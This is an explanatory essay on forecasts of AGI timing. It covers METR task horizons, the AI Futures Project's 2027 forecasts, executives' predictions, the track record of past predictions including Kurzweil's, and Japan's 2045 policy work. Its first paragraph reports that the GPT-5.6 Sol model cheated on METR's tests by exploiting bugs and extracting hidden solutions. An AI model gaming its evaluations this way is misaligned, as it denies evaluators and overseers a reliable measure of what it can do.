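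By June 2026, METR was struggling to measure the best models with its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot.

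Better tests could fix these problems, but they wouldn't settle which horizon corresponds to AGI. The month in the example is arbitrary, much like Kurzweil's billion. Lee adds that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, goals change, tasks depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

Ramez Naam thinks this difference is large enough to discredit the extrapolations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict. This finding covers only five months at one company, but performance on real tasks is much closer to what an economy would need.

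An extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models adding large numbers, where performance suddenly became much better once users prompted the models to work step by step. Extrapolating a smooth curve would not have predicted that jump, and researchers disagree about how often to expect such jumps.

### The AI Futures Project and 2027

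The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, combines trends like METR's into detailed scenarios. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes the arrival of superhuman AI. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can, for example, give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still have a median in the 2030s.

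The group now uses a computer model in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Each forecaster enters a range of values for the uncertain quantities, runs many simulations, and adjusts the result for anything they think the model leaves out. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on the forecaster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

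In November 2026 the group moved sharply towards earlier dates because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure too.

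Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from this that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. If one starts from 1.9, METR's estimate using Anthropic's own index of test results, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72.

They then forecast the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They tried several methods:

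| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
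| Keep only the simulations in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

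The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on evidence about one company, so a mistake in that evidence would affect them together. The February 2027 date has a further weakness because it relies only on simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026, which had less than a 4 per cent chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. These simulations are a small set of unusually fast futures, where the forecasters have the least reason to trust the model. They acknowledge that the model went wrong and had not worked out why when they published.

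The METR report is also difficult to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam's figures, which show slower progress, come from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR and Naam could therefore both be right about the companies they studied.

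Some people who take the report seriously still doubt the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and worries that others now expect full superintelligence that year.

The group's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition that is particularly important for lawmakers. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice and 2027 passed quietly, the forecast would not have been wrong. The forecasters are also campaigning for a policy, though their alarm about the date may well be why.

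### What company heads know and what they stand to gain

By April 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These executives can see unreleased models and internal research plans, but they rarely explain how they use this information to arrive at a date. Officials still hear their predictions, and the European Commission has relied on them.

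Anthropic has been more specific than most in expecting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company with making a prediction at all, but criticises it for leaving the test vague and giving no intermediate milestones. Without milestones, outsiders can't tell before the deadline whether the forecast is on course. The post's author thought the forecast unlikely to come true.

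More recent statements describe a process without giving a year. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that he expected RSI to speed up the company's progress over the next twelve months.

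An earnings call is addressed to investors, who find a company more attractive if it seems close to a transformative product. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while METR examined its data. The incentive isn't entirely one-sided, because predicting superhuman machines also invites regulation, and Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. But Portfolio reports that company heads expect much faster progress than FRI's median expert does.

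Inside access does give them real information. Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was 1.7 times, and METR's index figure rose to 1.9 because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

Working inside a company doesn't guarantee good judgement, however. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A chief executive who hears such figures every day could sincerely believe in a date that is much too early.

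### Current dates

The table gives the most recent predicted dates from these sources as of November 2026. Each date is a median unless marked otherwise. The rows for AGI use different tests for what counts as AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition | Month of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2042 | No major disruption to science | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to do all occupations | 2098 | Counts ability, whether or not employers use it | December 2024 |
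| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027, no probability | None stated | 2025 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | AGI, several tests | 2030 | None stated | Cited in December 2025 |
| FRI experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| FRI experts, recalculated | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2057 | None | April–May 2026 |
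| Cybernews poll | AGI | 2029–2031, middle respondent | None stated | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |

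## How accurate the predicted dates have been

Nobody can yet check the 2045 date, but the deadlines for many predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s have passed. All of those predictions were too early, unless the minority of researchers who think AGI already exists are right. Recent forecasts of how AI would perform on particular tests within a few years have more often underestimated progress.

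### Ninety-five old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level intelligence.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer if a source had polled several experts. If someone had dated only superintelligence, or only something short of human level, he used that year unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which gives a date 15 years ahead if read as a range and 30 if read as a deadline, so some of the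 dates depend heavily on his judgement.

Predicted dates for human-level AI vary widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding every date beyond 2100. Gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. Many of the predictions will therefore be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives.

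About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. One possible explanation is that forecasters prefer dates near enough to make their work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during their careers, though the data don't establish that motive. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence that predictions bunch around twenty years and little evidence that a bias is the cause. Any set of guesses will be more concentrated in some ranges than others, and almost two-thirds of these predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range.

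A less flattering theory is that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would fall within five years anyway, so the data hardly support the law.

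People often state the law more loosely, as the claim that forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes. The study didn't test that version, which would mean little even if it were true, because a 30-year-old could name almost any year in the next half-century and still fit it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, predicts the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97 and most people his age would have died.

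### The spreadsheet error

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the 2012 study's most striking claim, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had columns for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, one of them headed "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which exactly matched the study's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong had probably confused the forecasting method with the forecaster's expertise.

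The label "expert" seems to have meant that a prediction rested on expert intuition alone. An AI researcher who used a model to justify a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him could count as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups because they gave reasons for their predictions only sometimes. Grace noted that this overlap made the agreement between experts and non-experts less surprising. These duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but she found enough other doubtful cases to conclude that the comparison showed almost nothing about experts.

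Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Although the numbers are small, AGI researchers chose the 10–25 year range twice as often as other AI researchers did. People who think AGI is achievable are more likely to spend a career trying to build it, so the early dates may reflect who enters the field. AI Impacts guesses that this selection can move a group's median date by around two decades. It also expects dates that people volunteer in public to be earlier than survey answers, though by less than a decade.

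None of this shows which group is right. The wide spread and the Maes-Garreau result didn't depend on the faulty column, so they remain valid. The predictions are still bunched, but less tightly, since it now takes a fifteen-year range to include 36 per cent of them. Readers should also disregard the comparison of experts with non-experts where the 2014 paper repeats it.

### What the pioneers predicted

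A few early predictions come up in nearly every argument about AI dates. The table lists them and a chess prediction Kurzweil made in the 1980s, with their outcomes as of late 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines pass his test 30% of the time | 2000 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Computer beat the champion in 1997 |
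| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | 1978 | Missed, and Minsky disputed the quotation |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1980s | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
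| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the 1957 talk, which he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. They published it the next year. University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* lists the chess prediction among several in the paper. In the talk's most ambitious claim, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The blog takes the phrase to mean about ten years, which fits the chess prediction, but Simon set no deadline.

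Herbert Simon made a definite prediction in 1965. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes him as writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The prediction was about capability, so slow adoption by employers can't excuse the miss. The event he described is close to what surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), except that he didn't require the machines to be cheaper than people. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey put HLMI in 2042, 57 years after Simon's deadline. RealClearBooks suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing, which is a generous defence because the date was the main content of his forecast.

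Minsky's record is harder to judge. He helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers proposed that ten people working for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this wildly over-optimistic, since the problems remained unsolved almost sixty years later. Taken literally, however, the organisers predicted only an advance on at least one problem, and they gave no date for human-level AI.

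The prediction people usually hold against Minsky comes from a *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. The prediction was wrong, but the dispute over the quote makes it poor evidence about Minsky's judgement.

The early optimism was understandable. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), most of the first AI researchers expected to learn how people think within a few years. Armstrong and colleagues point out that computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. The Dartmouth organisers also knew computers as well as anyone alive, and one of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701. The philosopher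 Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, turned out to be right about how much trouble ambiguous language would cause, but an outsider judging by credentials would have believed the Dartmouth proposal over him.

Armstrong and colleagues explain such failures by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is work whose length people can estimate, because they know what to do and need only time and money. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, even though they know exactly what needs proving. Simon treated general intelligence as grind. Anyone who bases a date on computing power does the same, unless they can show that no new idea is needed.

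By the 1980s, chess programs already worked and got stronger with faster hardware, so Kurzweil could extend a trend, and his chess prediction came within a year of the right answer. There was no such trend to extend in 1957, when the earlier chess prediction was made. But a correct date for one task may reveal little about general intelligence, since the computer that beat the chess champion couldn't do much else.

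Good's prediction also failed, but he called the event only "more probable than not", so the chance of failure could be almost 50%. One failure isn't enough to judge whether his probability was unreasonable. That would require many such predictions from him and a count of how often the "probable" events happened.

Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, a success that lists of failed predictions leave out. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) stood by his predicted date range and called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome". The prediction is therefore conditional, and a nuclear war, for example, would excuse a missed date. His other prediction, that the means to create such intelligence would exist by 2023, is harder to judge because nobody can tell whether the means exist until somebody uses them.

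Vinge's 1993 paper also includes a way to check progress before 2030. He expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, because engineers would then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Computing power per dollar instead kept growing rapidly for many years afterwards. This counts in his favour, though it removes only one obstacle to the singularity.

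### Why the known failures are all too early

The table can make AI forecasters seem always too optimistic, partly because their track record is censored, meaning that nobody can yet score predictions whose deadlines lie ahead. When Armstrong and Sotala did their study in 2012, only 15 of the predictions had failed. The rest were still pending, and none had succeeded, because no forecast of human-level AI can succeed until somebody builds it.

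Suppose that five people made predictions in 1990, and that human-level AI actually arrives in 2040:

| Predicted year | Status in 2026 | Error, known in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Failed | 40 years too early |
| 2020 | Failed | 20 years too early |
| 2040 | Can't be scored | None |
| 2060 | Can't be scored | 20 years too late |
| 2080 | Can't be scored | 40 years too late |

Suppose the singularity arrives in 2040 and a group of forecasters' predicted dates average exactly 2040, so the group has no overall tendency to be early or late. Someone who checks in 2026 would see two failed predictions, both too early, and no successes. The forecaster who said 2080 would look prudent, although that guess is as far off as the one for 2000.

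Simon's prediction was wrong, and his deadline passed more than forty years ago. Censoring doesn't excuse such failures, but it does mean that a list of them can't show how accurate the pending dates are. One could still learn something by checking whether people seem to have produced the pending dates in the same way as the failed ones. In the 2012 data, the failed predictions had placed AI about as far ahead as the later ones did. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes, while AI Impacts treats the similarity as weak evidence that new information has had little effect on the dates.

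The list of failed predictions is also lopsided because sceptics seldom name a year. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". Programs that play chess, translate text and answer quiz questions have since crossed any boundary he could plausibly have meant, but his statement is never listed as a missed deadline because it gave no date.

### Grading Kurzweil

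Kurzweil's predictions are unusually useful for measuring accuracy because he published more than a hundred for a single year. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His score of 86 per cent combines the entirely and essentially correct predictions.

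Kurzweil cited that number in an interview recorded in Lev-Ram's *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (2017). Luu's *Futurist predictions* notes that other people often repeat it, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count, in which Kurzweil found only 108 predictions in the book and considered 102 of them (94 per cent) entirely or essentially correct.

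Armstrong and colleagues arranged an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Each volunteer graded at least ten statements, and one graded all 172. Anything that had come true by 2011 counted as true. In a later project, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

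| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Can't decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Volunteers judged 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, about half the score he gave himself. For his 2019 predictions, the figure was 24 per cent.

Predictions that were merely late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's own score and the volunteers' score. Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years, arguing that his book made predictions for decades, not exact years. Only 12 predictions needed this allowance, and he would still score 78 per cent without them. The volunteers also allowed two extra years.

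Most of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In his review, he counts this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He counts a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as true because a few companies and army units had them. He also defends the claim that people would "commonly" use three-dimensional chips, though he cites analysts who expected one important type to make up 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. If "commonly" can mean that a product exists somewhere, the predictions are much easier to get right but would have been much less useful to someone planning in 1999.

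The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. A volunteer in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil the results* gives the example of a passage in which Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true. Counted this way, the passage scores 50 per cent, though the correct prediction was mostly that local roads would not change. Graders can also count errors differently when several predictions depend on one that fails. If three predicted services require a device that nobody built, a grader can count one mistake or four.

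Either the volunteers or Kurzweil could also have the facts wrong. Commenters in that discussion suggest that the volunteers may not know about the newest products, and that Kurzweil tends to think technologies are more widespread than they are. One proposal was to show the volunteers his evidence and see how many grades they changed, which would separate ignorance from disagreement about the wording.

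Self-grading seems to produce high scores. In Hinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist calls Kurzweil's assessment "essentially sound" and reports that his own review of forecasts from the 1990s found 88 per cent correct or essentially correct. The independent grading is more believable because its organisers randomised the order and had less at stake, though it used only nine volunteers.

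Whether 42 per cent is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive because many of the statements were specific, such as Kurzweil's prediction that people would combine idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers. Other statements were easy, such as the prediction that a human underclass would still exist in 2019. A fair comparison would need the score of a well-informed person who judged the same statements in 1999.

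The fall from 42 to 24 per cent suggests that Kurzweil's predictions become less accurate the further ahead he looks, although the volunteers and the statements were different. Some of the 2019 predictions may have been too early. A commenter noted in about 2020 that automatic captions and usable translation apps had arrived only in the previous few years. He also argued that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. Virtual reality was a particular weakness, and the 2019 graders rejected the prediction of a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch.

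If this pattern holds, Kurzweil's 2029 date is more likely to be right than his 2045 date. Building a machine that passes a Turing test is mainly a matter of software. Connecting millions of brains to outside computers requires new hardware inside living people, and he has tended to expect those kinds of change too soon.

### Short-range forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated how much AI would advance within a few years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

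A single result that was given a 2.3 per cent chance could be bad luck, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. A similar thing happened in 2026. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for December, and the increase from 1.5 hours was more than 80 per cent of what the experts had expected over eight months.

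The experts' longer forecasts look even more cautious. They thought AI would probably reach 8-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. If task length then takes until the middle of 2030 to reach 8 hours, each doubling takes almost three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Comparing the medians of two questions can also mislead, as with the panel's AGI forecast. Still, many of them seem to have followed the recent trend for a few months and then assumed much slower progress.

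In 2026 the institute judged that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its experts also raised their average rating of AI's likely importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 out of ten, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. On this scale, electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The changes were small, and three-quarters of the panel moved by a point or less, but people whose forecasts were already accurate would have no reason to keep revising them in the same direction.

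*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of superhuman AI, erred in the opposite direction. Early in 2026 its authors compared its description of 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had progressed at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, although most of the developments described in words were on schedule. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three. The forecasters graded themselves, but unlike Kurzweil's grade, theirs was unflattering, which is some reason to trust it. It covers less than one year, however, and METR's later evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that progress has since become faster.

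Over roughly the same period, a panel of mostly cautious people predicted slower progress than occurred, while a group known for early dates predicted faster progress than occurred. Good short-range forecasts of AI probably lie somewhere between the two. A forecaster can also underestimate AI's test scores and still expect AI to match people overall too early, since real jobs are messier than tests.

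### Judging a date twenty years away

A forecast made now for 2046 is for a date as far ahead as Simon's was in 1965. The forecasts in the 2012 data had a standard deviation of 26 years. If the likely error of the 2046 forecast is about as large, the range is 2020 to 2072, of which nearly half a century is still to come. Even this range may be too narrow, because the standard deviation measures only how much forecasters disagree, and they could all be wrong together. AI Impacts thinks the combined distribution may still be informative when most of the individual dates are not. A range of forecasts is therefore more useful to a government than any single year in it.

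Kurzweil's 24 per cent is the closest thing to a measured success rate for predictions made twenty years ahead. It does not imply a 24 per cent chance of a singularity in 2045, because most of the predictions concerned consumer products and social habits, which are far smaller changes, and he first published the 2045 date forty years in advance.

The recent surprises make it risky to correct for the old failures by adding a decade or two to every date. That correction would have made the olympiad forecasts even less accurate. But the surprises don't justify moving every date earlier either, because the error on a question that resolves within three years is very weak evidence of what will happen after 2040, particularly if the later event needs an idea that nobody has had.

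One difference between the two kinds of forecast is how soon forecasters get feedback. Research on expert judgement that Armstrong and Sotala review finds that people predict best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters who answer questions about next December can do this every year, but someone who predicts a singularity in 2046 must wait twenty years for a result. Long-range forecasters can partly make up for this by publishing what they expect to see in two, five and ten years if their date is correct.

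In surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait more than halved between 2016 and 2024, so the researchers were evidently responding to something. If they had been naming a year twenty years ahead out of habit, the wait would have stayed at about twenty years. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his wait has shrunk from thirty years to three, though he may well be wrong.

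## How 2045 entered Japanese policy and the first international AI principles

In 2015 a study group of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications looked at the future of society up to about 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity. Most of the group doubted that machines would equal people by then, but the group still called for principles to guide AI research. Within a year the ministry was proposing such principles to other governments. This is one of the best-documented cases of the date entering official work, and the same documents show where it later disappeared.

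### The "2045 problem"

Many people in Japan already knew the date as the "2045 problem". Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University had published a book with that title in 2012, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"*. Hiroguchi (2015), in *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("Latest trends on the singularity"), mentions a television series on the future that the broadcaster NHK showed in January 2015 and a special issue of a computing society's journal on whether the singularity was thirty years away.

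The study group first met on 6 February 2015. The ministry's papers for that day, *インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像に関する研究会 第１回 議事次第* (2015) ("Agenda of the first meeting"), include draft terms of reference, whose second sentence cites the argument that computers will surpass people in 2045 and take over the leading role in developing technology. The officials used this prediction to illustrate how fast computing was advancing, but didn't endorse it.

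The study group's final report for the ministry, *インテリジェント化が加速する ICT の未来像に関する研究会 報告書 2015* (2015) ("Report 2015 of the study group on the future of increasingly intelligent ICT"), called it a coincidence that its thirty-year outlook ended in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. It noted that the outlook's starting year, 2015, was thirty years after Japan opened its telephone market to competition and twenty years after the internet came into general use.

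This is hard to accept, since the members knew of the date from their first meeting. The ministry also didn't usually look thirty years ahead. In the same year's white paper, in the chapter *ICTの更なる進化* ("The further evolution of ICT"), it looked ahead only to about 2030. Officials most likely chose 2045 because people were already talking about it, and the anniversaries gave them a more sober reason.

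### What the group thought would happen by 2045

Jun Murai, a dean at Keio University, chaired the group of twelve. Half the members were executives at technology companies, including Fujitsu, NTT Data and Intel's Japanese arm. The others included engineers, an economist, a psychologist and a journalist, but no lawyer.

The group discussed whether anyone could build AI that completely surpasses human intelligence, when that might happen, and whether such an AI could reproduce itself. Most members expected AI to be better than people at some things by 2045 but not to match them overall, because human abilities depend on having a body and living in a society. Some thought that copying the brain in software might still produce a superior mind. The group considered it possible that AI would surpass people after 2045, but it gave no probabilities and no test for whether a machine had matched a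 person's physical and social abilities.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Report 2015* (2015), the official English abstract, makes this conclusion less clear. The Japanese text calls 2045 the "year of judgement", meaning the year about which members had to give an opinion. The abstract calls it "a tentative goal", so a foreign official who read only the English could have thought Japan aimed to build such machines by 2045.

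Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, had questioned the argument for an intelligence explosion at the first meeting. According to the ministry's minutes, he said that a computer could do nearly everything human intelligence does and still be far from able to redesign its own program. He worried more about what people would do with very capable machines, such as using them in war or letting one company monopolise them.

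In its report's chapter on the singularity, the group wrote that whether the singularity would arrive was not the most important issue. The group was certain that machines with advanced judgement and creativity, possibly comparable to people's, would exist in the near future, and it wanted governments to make policy on that assumption.

Another chapter is more specific than "near future": the group expected AI to approach human ability in a wide range of fields in about fifteen years, or around 2030, and to take over some decisions and creative work. Its practical recommendations therefore rested on a date much closer than 2045. The group was more cautious than Kurzweil about 2045, but "certain" was a strong word for the nearer date, given the poor record of such predictions.

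The group listed five tasks to start at once, and the first was to write principles for research and development. It suggested the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a model. Under these laws a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself if the other two laws allow it. Since such rules are abstract, the group also wanted more concrete guidelines and gave four examples:

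- People should have final control over what an artificial intelligence does.
- The system should withstand cyberattacks and attempts to confuse its sensors.
- It should protect privacy.
- Developers should analyse and manage risks.

None of the four mentions the singularity. Final human control would matter most if machines became more intelligent than people, but it is also a sensible requirement for a factory robot.

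### The proposal at Takamatsu

In February 2016 the ministry convened a larger conference of experts to assess the effects of AI. The discussion paper for the first meeting, the ministry's *討議用資料１ 問題の所在* (2016) ("Discussion paper 1: the issues"), reused the 2015 group's definitions and its stages of coexistence between people and machines. Murai was a member again, according to the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議及び分科会構成員一覧* ("List of members"), this time alongside several legal scholars and a practising lawyer. The conference soon renamed itself after "AI networking", the linking of AI systems with one another, because it expected this to be the central development.

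The conference still alluded to 2045 in the preface to its interim report, where it hoped that people thirty years later, when some predict the singularity will have arrived, would look back and value its work. A footnote cites both Kurzweil's prediction and the 2015 study group. The ministry also estimated in its slides that AI networking would directly add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output in 2045. That estimate uses 2045 as an ordinary planning year and doesn't depend on a singularity.

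Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2016. On 29 April, its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight basic principles for AI to her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu. That October, the economist Shiba (2016) described the meeting in *Issues of Security and Ethical Responsibility that Accompany the Development of AI* and linked her proposal to the "immediate tasks" in the conference's interim report. Shared members, shared concepts and a published list of tasks therefore connect the 2015 group to the Takamatsu proposal, and they are much better evidence of a link than the order of events alone.

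The other ministers did not adopt the eight principles, but Takaichi said she had general support for further discussion, the Japan Times reported. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), written by a ministry official, says the participants agreed that G7 countries should lead international discussions with a view to a non-binding framework.

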